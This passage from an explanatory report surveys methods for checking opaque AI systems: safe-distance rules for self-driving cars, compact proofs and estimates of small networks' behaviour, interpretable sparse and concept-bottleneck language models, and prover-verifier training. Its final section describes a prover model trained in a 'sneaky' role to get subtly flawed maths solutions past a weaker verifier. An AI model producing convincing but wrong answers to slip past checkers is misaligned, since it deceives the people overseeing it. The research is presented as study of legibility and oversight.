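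The design of the software determines how much of it engineers can test separately. In a modular design, one part turns the camera, radar and lidar (laser) signals into a list of objects and lanes, another predicts how the objects will move, and a third plans the car's path. In an end-to-end design, a single neural network turns the sensor signals into a path or steering commands.

The case for a single network is that any list drawn up in advance leaves things out, such as a road worker's gesture or the look of a driver about to pull out. Small errors in one module can also cause errors in the next. An end-to-end network can keep whatever information helps, and developers can train the whole network to drive better. They also have fewer rules and interfaces to maintain.

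Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* describes a large model whose parts pass learned signals to one another and train together, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces structured outputs, including objects and the layout of the road. Waymo says it includes these outputs so that it can check the system while it drives, give clearer feedback in training, and run simulations efficiently without generating every camera image.

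The construction closures illustrate the first two reasons. If a car drives past a row of cones into a closure, engineers can check whether the cones were on its list of objects. If they were missing, the fault is in perception, but if they were listed, the fault is in how the car interpreted them or planned its path, which requires a different repair. With a purely end-to-end network, engineers would see only that the car drove into the closure. They could train the network on more closures, but it would be harder to tell whether they had fixed the cause.

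The separate parts are still opaque networks, so this makes the car easier to test but doesn't explain how the networks recognise a cone. Engineers can also check only what they chose to list. If the list has no entry for "lane closed by police", they can't look up whether the car detected a closure.

### Mobileye's rules for safe distances

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, did not want to rely on mileage alone. It estimated that demonstrating a thousandfold improvement on human drivers would take 30 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety*. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of mathematical limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Any kind of planner can suggest a manoeuvre, and a simple program checks whether the manoeuvre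 would break a limit.

The best-known limit is the distance to the car in front. Suppose that car brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the car behind is travelling at v and the one in front at u, and the front car can brake at no more than B, the safe distance is

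d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if that is negative. The first two terms are the distance covered before the rear car brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), the response time is half a second, and a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 55 metres. If the rear car can also brake at 8 metres per second squared, the distance falls to 19 metres. The proof holds for any values, but the developer has to choose them. Cautious values make a car leave gaps that other drivers will fill, and less cautious ones may be wrong on a wet road.

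Other limits cover sideways distance, right of way and places where a parked car could hide a pedestrian. Mobileye's researchers proved that no collisions occur if every road user obeys the limits, and that a car obeying them never causes one. The limits are a formal specification, which perception lacks, and they let engineers restrict an opaque planner without understanding it.

But a car that keeps its distance and never causes a crash can still be hit from behind, as Waymo's often are. The proof also assumes that the car knows the position and speed of everything around it, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the cameras miss. And RSS alone would not have kept the three cars out of the closure on Highway 101. A lane closed off by cones may have no vehicle in it for hundreds of metres, so a car that has not recognised the closure can enter it while keeping a safe distance from everyone.

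## A small transformer: shorter proofs from understanding the network

The tools that verified the aircraft and image networks used the networks' weights, but nobody had to explain how the networks worked. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation reduces the computation needed for verification. They chose a task simple enough to check every possible input, so they could compare the accuracy each proof guaranteed with the model's actual accuracy.

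The network is a one-layer transformer with about 8,300 parameters. It receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average a copy gave the right answer for about 99.92% of all possible inputs.

### What the network had learned

Mechanistic interpretability means using a trained network's weights to work out what procedure the network follows. Gross and colleagues did this for one copy and found two main circuits, parts of the network that each carry out one identifiable task.

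One circuit gives more attention to larger input numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. With the input 20, 50, 51, 52, about 73% of the attention goes to 52, 21% to 51 and 6% to 50. The other circuit copies the numbers into the output scores in proportion to the attention they received, so 52 gets the highest score.

This account is slightly incomplete. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, although only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such small numbers. The network also has parts that respond to the order of the numbers, and a path that bypasses the attention step, but both have little effect. Removing the influence of order on attention changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. Measurements on all 151 copies fitted the same account.

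### Three proofs of the network's accuracy

Each proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This is a much stronger specification than local robustness because it covers every input and requires the right answer. It is possible here because the task is to pick the largest of four numbers, so the right answer is known for every input.

A proof consists of a general argument that a calculation never overstates the accuracy of a network with this design, plus a record of running that calculation on one network. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it contains.

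| Proof | What it goes through | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. This requires no knowledge of how the network works and gives the network's exact accuracy, but each extra number in the input would make the proof at least 64 times as long.

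The cubic proof uses the network's layout and the finding that order hardly matters. For the input 5, 30, 52, 40, the program checks only simpler inputs that also end in 40 and whose other three places hold 52 and copies of one smaller number, such as 5 or 30. The network averages what it copies, so a mixture of 5 and 30 can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. If the network is right about all the simpler inputs, it must therefore be right about the original. Each simpler input stands in for many others, which is why the proof is so much shorter.

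The guarantee weakens because the program assumes the most harmful order of the numbers and counts an input as wrong if any simpler version fails. About 4.6% of inputs fail this check even though the network gets them right.

The sub-cubic proof is too short to check numbers three at a time. Instead, it groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the network copies the most harmful of them. This assumption weakens the result only slightly if small numbers get little attention, as the explanation implies. The program also calculates the worst effect of each part of the network separately and adds the results, even though there may be no single input that produces them all.

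Suppose, in an invented example, that one part of the network adds 5 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is 30 and subtracts 4 when it is 40. Another part subtracts 4 at 30 and adds 5 at 40. The lead is 1 in both cases, but adding the two parts' separate worst cases gives −8. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by moving the predictable part of one effect into the other before looking for the worst case. In the example, this gives the true lead of 1. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof certifies only 35% accuracy.

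### How understanding affected the proofs

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof methods. They measured the understanding behind each one by counting the values someone would still have to observe to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the method's explanation of the network was right. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ values, one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each input. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic one about 2¹³. Methods that left fewer values unexplained generally had shorter proofs.

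The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof that covers the copying circuit. They knew that the circuit copies, but not how its matrices produce the copying, so the program had to multiply the matrices out in full.

For the same length of proof, a more faithful explanation also gave a better guarantee. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the whole table of attention values with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The more it dominated in a copy, the more accuracy the proof certified, but the relationship was loose and accounted for 41% of the variation between copies in the kind of proof where it was clearest.

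The operation counts leave out the researchers' work in explaining the network. For this network, brute force is easier, since a graphics processor can do 141 trillion operations in well under an hour. The shorter proofs would become worthwhile for longer inputs. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs to check, while the cubic proof would be only about six times as long.

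Random testing is a stronger alternative to the proof than brute force is. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, which is far more informative than a guarantee of at least 70%. The proof is better only for someone who needs certainty or worries about failures too rare to show up in 10,000 trials.

### Why the worst cases add up

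The attention table is the product of four matrices. Each matrix is a simple pattern plus many small leftover terms in which the researchers saw no structure. In the real network, these terms largely cancel out. A proof cannot assume that they do, so it has to use the most harmful value for each one.

If 100 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.1 at random, their total is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. Multiplying several matrices makes this gap much wider. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee.

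The method used to limit the leftovers can greatly affect how much accuracy a proof certifies. One proof simplified the path that bypasses attention and put a crude limit on what was left over. It certified 0.0003% accuracy, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A better limit on the same leftovers raised this to 63%.

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up. If so, a researcher could understand everything important about a network and still be unable to write a short proof about it.

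### Later proofs and a small language model

Researchers have since applied the method to networks that learned group operations, which are rules for combining things, like adding hours on a clock. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation again produced a better guarantee from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network, since an inaccurate explanation gives a weak guarantee and a complicated one gives a long proof.

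People had to write all of these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how a program could do it instead. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of the first one with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof follows those features from layer to layer and limits how far the description can drift from the real network:

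error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times what any one layer added.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got a meaningful limit for some individual layers but none for the whole model. Much of the new error arises where several features affect the same unit at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's reconstruction error about 20% larger. The errors were still too large for a useful guarantee, and the paper describes the method as "not yet practically applicable to large models". Developers can also train the model itself to have simpler circuits.

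### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, is trying to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights instead of analysing worst cases. It wants good estimates that take less computation than running the network on random inputs and averaging the results (sampling).

ARC cares most about rare disasters, for which sampling works badly. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a disaster that happens only if three independent one-in-a-million events coincide. Seeing it once would take about 10¹⁸ random trials. Someone who knew how the disaster came about could estimate each event's probability separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the three probabilities.

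ARC expects that a full explanation of a network may be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read, and it wants a program that can use such an explanation. If this worked, people could use the program to verify a network without understanding the network themselves.

#### Tiny trained networks

So far ARC can do this only for extremely small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of them, including several trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

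The smallest of these has 10 fitted numbers and compares two inputs. Its output follows a different straight-line formula in each of six regions, and ARC checked the regions one by one. In two of them the formula is slightly off, which leaves a narrow band of inputs that the model gets wrong. ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the width of this band using a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of trials.

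ARC roughly matched sampling on a network with 32 fitted numbers, but failed on the next one it studied closely, which has 432 fitted numbers and finds the second-largest of ten inputs with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of this network's 16 units do. Several of them track the largest input so far, leaving out one recent input. ARC used this idea to build by hand a somewhat larger network that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units are more densely connected, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It says matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

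Gross and colleagues' network is about 19 times larger, but they set an easier standard. The accuracy they proved was allowed to be well below the true accuracy, and their proofs did not have to compete with sampling.

#### Wide random networks

ARC has done better with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary layered networks with random weights, whose inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve.

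The average output of a single ReLU unit can be calculated exactly, without sampling. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it to within about 0.01 by sampling would take about 3,400 samples. In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and the sum is again close to a bell curve, so the calculation can continue layer by layer. Bound propagation works through the network in a similar way, but it carries forward the most extreme possible values, while this method carries forward averages, correlations and small departures from the bell curve.

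Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers a simplified kind of unit, but they used ReLUs in their experiments. With 256 units per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for those with four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because the researchers have not optimised the code.

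The results for rare events are more promising. The method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random trials. That many random trials would usually produce no such event.

Depth remains a problem for ARC's methods. In June 2026, ARC announced a public contest to improve on them. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that in a phase with 32-layer networks, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's reference method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The organisers then switched to wider networks with 16 layers to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

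### How far this is from practical models

Training breaks the assumption that makes the random case manageable. It creates specific patterns among many units at once, and ARC's method discards most of these as negligible. ARC hopes to watch a network during training and record each pattern as it forms, but a researcher there wrote in June 2026 that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. There is some evidence from trained models. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use the internals of small language models have beaten plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, though those models had at most four layers.

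Another obstacle is that nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. Gross and colleagues could list every input, and Wu and colleagues had a formula for theirs, but ARC would have to learn about the inputs from examples and then calculate how the model responds to them. It would also need a mathematical definition of the harmful behaviour whose probability it wants to estimate, and the ARC researcher wrote that the group had recently spent very little time on that.

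## Language models built to be understood

Gross and colleagues explained a network that was already trained. Developers can also change the training to make a network easier to understand, then measure how much accuracy it loses. They have to measure this for language models because Rudin's argument that noise lets simple models match complex ones does not extend to language.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means a more accurate model.

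Researchers at OpenAI found that their readable models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. But Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, reported a small penalty for interpretability that does not grow as models get larger.

### Training with almost no connections

In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero. Each neuron draws on many others and tends to respond to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

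These models start out dense. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually lowers the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training, so that the model can adjust to using only the weights that will remain. The training text was Python code written by other OpenAI models.

The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. In one, it has to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to the two in different ways.

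Gao and colleagues used pruning to find the part of the model that does a task. A separate program leaves the weights unchanged and learns an on-off switch for every node. A node is a single neuron or a single channel that carries a value into or out of a layer. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value, so it no longer carries information about the current text. The program searches for the smallest set of nodes that still achieves a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. These nodes and the non-zero weights between them, called edges, form the circuit. The researchers measure interpretability by the number of edges, so a circuit with fewer edges counts as more interpretable.

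They also tried the reverse, switching off only the circuit. Performance on the task collapsed, so the model depends on those nodes.

### How the model closes a quotation

Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The circuit chooses the closing mark in three steps.

1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it shows where the quotation began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
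2. At the end of the text, a later attention head looks back for the place where the first neuron was active and copies the second neuron's value from there.
3. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full on one page. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes on ordinary training text and found that some kept exactly the same meaning but others did not.

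### What the small circuits cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that were about equally accurate, as measured by their loss on Python code. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. However, training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense one.

Better engineering could remove some of that, but some comes from how chips work. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second that way and about 60 trillion any other way. When the non-zero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply many zeros or use the slower method.

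Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number of weights fixed, makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss. This is the claimed trade-off between accuracy and understandability. The researchers could improve both by making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights. Training can then place each connection in more positions, and each neuron has fewer connections. But the larger model takes more compute to train, because current training methods still process the extra zeros.

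Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think models built this way are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. They hope instead to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and then look for the patterns they find in larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists the same two obstacles, model size and the amount of computing needed, as unsolved.

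The researchers have also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with a translator between them before every attention or neuron layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quotation mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect. If this worked in general, a developer could run the dense model, which needs less compute, and study the sparse one. But the sparse model would be a post-hoc explanation, and it could be wrong wherever the two models differ.

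### A failure that followed from a circuit

In another task, the model must close a Python list. A flat list, such as [1, 2, 3], ends with one bracket, and a list of lists ends with two. Gao and colleagues worked out how the model determines the number of brackets.

1. Certain channels become active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages this activity over all the tokens so far. The result serves as the model's measure of how deeply nested the list is.
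3. A second head compares the average with a threshold. Above it, the model closes with two brackets.

The weakness is in the second step, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.07. If two opening brackets appear in 20 tokens, the average is 0.10 and the model correctly closes with two. If they appear in 60 tokens, the average falls to 0.03 and the model wrongly closes with one.

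Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model, not just the pruned circuit, and it did fail on long nested lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment above a flat list, which made the model close the list with two brackets.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the circuit, like the asthma rule, led to a test that can be used on opaque models too.

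### Whether the circuits show what the model does

The bracket circuit is better supported than most because it led to correct predictions about the complete model. It was also one of only three circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand. They picked these three because the circuits looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day.

For the rest, the evidence is mainly that the pruned circuit still does the task and that the model fails without it. But the pruning program searches for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers, and that set might work differently on its own than inside the full model. A stricter test sets the supposedly irrelevant nodes to their values on other, randomly chosen texts instead of freezing them at their averages. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test.

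Jacob Drori repeated their main results in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) but found evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the model's real computation. This weakens the 16-fold figure, because a small circuit is useful only if the model uses it.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without using pruning or tasks. They set one non-zero weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A commercial language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for those places, such as "just after a verb of speaking". The researchers tested the best rule on text that wasn't used to write the rules.

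A weight counted as interpretable only if it met three conditions. Restoring it only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%, and the rule could apply to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a rule that held up |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
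| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and a training text. Sparsity increased about sixfold the share of weights that had a short description that worked. This supports the claim that sparse models are easier to understand, and it does not rely on pruned circuits. However, even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no such description. Many of those weights hardly affect the output, but even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter had one.

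### Steerling-8B and its concept bottleneck

Guide Labs instead left most of the network unchanged and made its last step readable with a concept bottleneck. This kind of layer forces a model's output to pass through features with human-readable names. A bird classifier, for example, might first score features such as wing colour and beak shape, then choose the species from those scores alone.

A model that writes about any subject needs far more concepts than a bird classifier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company drew up its list. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and a program grouped and filtered the tags into 33,732 named concepts. They range from broad topics such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and some describe tone. A smaller model then labelled the whole training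 text, about 11 billion passages, with these concepts.

Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters and 32 transformer layers. For each position in the text, these layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The concept module splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Each concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers, which training adjusts. The module estimates how active each concept is and multiplies that concept's list by the estimate. The results for the named concepts add up to k. The results for another 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learns in training, add up to u. The rest of h is ε.

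The output layer scores each possible token y by multiplying h by a list of weights, w, for that token. Multiplication distributes over addition, so

score(y) = k·w + u·w + ε·w,

and the first two terms split further into one number per concept. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at any position, so a full account of a score has at most 160 concept terms plus the remainder.

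In an example with invented numbers, the model is about to write "goal". The concept "football" adds 3.0 to the word's score, "sports commentary" adds 1.2, unnamed concepts add 2.5 and the remainder subtracts 0.7. The total is 6.0, which is exactly the score the model uses. An operator who wants the model to write less about football can turn that concept down without retraining the model.

### What the exact sum leaves unexplained

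The sum is always exact because the remainder is defined as h minus all the other parts. It would be exact even if the concepts were chosen at random, for any language model, although nearly all of h would then be in the remainder. The usefulness of the split depends on how large the remainder is and whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Guide Labs reduces the remainder by randomly dropping it during training, so the model learns not to depend on it. In the finished base model, concepts account for 87.6% of the output scores, counting positive and negative contributions alike. But three quarters of the concepts have no names, and this figure includes them. In the "goal" example, named concepts contribute 4.2, unnamed ones 2.5 and the remainder 0.7 in the other direction, so the concepts' share is 91%. The share would be the same if named concepts contributed 0.5 and unnamed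 ones 6.2, although a reader would then learn very little.

Madsen and colleagues tested the names by asking a language model to rate how well each concept's name fits the tokens the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a study with human judges, people rated the machine-written names above names suggested by other people. However, the human study tested whether a name suits a group of words from the training text, not whether the concept inside Steerling-8B matches its name.

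A concept can also encode more than its name describes, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The sum would show the concept's contribution correctly, but a reader would still misunderstand it.

One of their smaller experiments suggests that accurate concept names contribute little to a model's accuracy. During training, they often gave the output layer the correct concept labels in place of the model's own predictions. When they phased this out completely, the model was just as accurate, but the names' rating stalled near 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7.

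The company's measure of how well the model detects concepts is also hard to interpret, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage had ten concepts, a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.003, compared with 0.002 for the finished model.

Changing a concept and watching the output is a more direct test. Madsen and colleagues amplified randomly chosen concepts and had a language model rate, from 0 to 2, how strongly each appeared in the resulting text and how well the text read. The base model averaged 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality, so the concepts do influence what the model writes, but amplifying them makes the writing somewhat worse. When the researchers instead named the concept in the prompt, an earlier version of the model scored 0.91 for the concept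 and 1.59 for quality, which is about as good overall.

The largest gap in understanding is in the layers before the bottleneck. The sum shows that "football" raised the score of "goal", but not why the 32 transformer layers marked "football" as active. Those layers are as opaque as in any other model. AsymMirai has a similar limit, since its readable last step depends on an opaque image network. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

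### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it. Some were ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and others were diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in hidden tokens a block at a time. The researchers trained several sizes of each at each of four amounts of computing power, then fitted curves to the lowest loss at each amount.

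The concept module takes up a smaller share of a larger model. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter core and 4% in Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs expects it to account for less than 1% in frontier models. The company concludes from the fitted curves that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty.

The second column below is calculated from the fitted exponents. The last column gives the loss each curve would approach with unlimited compute, and its 90% interval.

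| Model | Fall in loss from ten times the computing | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues do not believe that models with concepts improve faster and eventually become more accurate than models without them, although these figures would mean that if taken literally. They explain that every model, whatever its size, had to carry the same library of concepts. In the smallest models, the library left little room for anything else, so their losses were unusually high. As the models grew, the library took up a smaller share of their capacity and the loss fell quickly.

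This explanation is probably right, but it undermines the conclusion about how much loss is added by making the model use concepts. That added loss could grow with model size and be hidden by a larger drop in the loss added by the library. Suppose the library adds 0.30 to the loss of the smallest model and nothing to the largest, while the loss added by making the model use concepts rises from 0 to 0.10. The total gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.10, which would look like an improvement. Smaller models with smaller libraries would help separate the two effects.

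The intervals are also too wide to answer the question. The eventual loss of the diffusion model with concepts could be from 0.14 to 2.47, and that number largely determines the curve's predictions for models much bigger than those tested.

Madsen and colleagues checked one such prediction. Their better curve, fitted only to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly accurate for a model so much larger, and it shows that the loss of these models is predictable, but it doesn't show that the concepts leave performance unharmed. The slightly higher loss is what we would expect if the concepts hurt performance more as models grow, but problems with the training run could equally explain it.

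The company also reports that its measures of interpretability improve with scale. All four did in the small models, but the evidence is less clear at full size. One measure is the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted from computing alone but much worse than the 0.62 predicted from model size and training data together. The overlap rose to 2.86 after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions.

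### Benchmarks against other models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and on six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
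| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |

The six other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. The gap is much wider among the instruction-trained models, where Steerling-8B is 26% below the other five models' average of 45.4.

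Neither gap isolates the effect of the concept module, which might account for most of the gap or none of it. Steerling-8B was trained with less computing power and on different data, which included little mathematics and code. Its first training run also went partly wrong. The program hid a growing share of the text, up to about 80%, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell by roughly a quarter from their peak. A second, shorter run repaired much of the damage.

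The obvious remedy is to train a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data in the same way, but without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues made such comparisons only on small models. The company also has a commercial interest in the result. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) presents models that people can audit and steer as the company's whole purpose, and Adebayo is both its chief executive and the supervisor of the Steerling project. The measurements shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, since several are unflattering, but it would be better if someone outside the company ran the missing comparison.

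### Two meanings of "understandable"

OpenAI and Guide Labs faced such different tradeoffs mainly because they were trying to make different things understandable. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted people to be able to follow a computation from input to output, one connection at a time, which requires restricting every weight in the network. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs wanted people to be able to see which concepts contributed to each output and change them, which requires adding a module at the end without restricting how the rest of the network computes.

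If Steerling-8B closed a long nested list with one bracket too few, its concept module might show that a concept such as "Python lists" had raised the score of the wrong answer. It would not show that the model was averaging brackets over the length of the text, because that would happen in the layers before the bottleneck. A reader could use Gao and colleagues' circuit to predict that longer lists would fail, but could not predict this from Steerling-8B's concepts.

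However, Gao and colleagues' method has produced only a handful of explained circuits, for very simple choices in Python such as how to close a quotation. These circuits don't help someone who wants to know whether a medical answer drew on advertising language. Steerling-8B gives a list of concepts for anything it writes, so that person could look for the advertising concept and reduce its influence.

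Guide Labs' own experiments suggest that its method's small drop in performance depends on how much it leaves unexplained. In a test with models of about 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder, so that every output had to come entirely from named and unnamed concepts. Prediction error was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a benchmark with four possible answers to each question, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues judged the drop too large and kept the remainder.

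## Machine-written answers that can be checked

Guide Labs and OpenAI's researchers tried to make a language model's workings readable. Developers can instead leave the model opaque and check each answer before anyone relies on it, as long as checking an answer is easier than finding it. But a model trained only to give correct answers may write answers that are very hard to check.

### Training a model to write for a checker

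In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for getting the final answer right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where readers most need to spot mistakes.

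The alternative was to train the strong model, called the prover, against a much weaker one, called the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. It stood in for a human reader who is less capable than the model. Each round had four steps:

1. The researchers collected solutions from the prover, half of them right and half wrong, to problems whose answers they already knew.
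2. The verifier learned from these to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover trained against that verifier, in one of two roles chosen at random. The "helpful" role rewarded correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" role rewarded incorrect solutions that it scored highly.
4. Training stopped once the sneaky solutions scored as high as the helpful ones. The new solutions joined the verifier's training data, and both models returned to their starting state for the next round.

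A correct solution that scores 0.8 above the average for its problem earns 0.8 in the helpful role and loses 0.8 in the sneaky role. Any solution that scores below average loses 1 in either role, so the prover's first priority is to be convincing. When Kirchner and colleagues prioritized correctness instead, the verifier did not become steadily harder to mislead. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without judging the maths.

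With the original rewards, the prover needed more and more training to get wrong solutions past the verifier. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones could be sound apart from one subtle flaw, such as an equation that did not match the wording of the problem.

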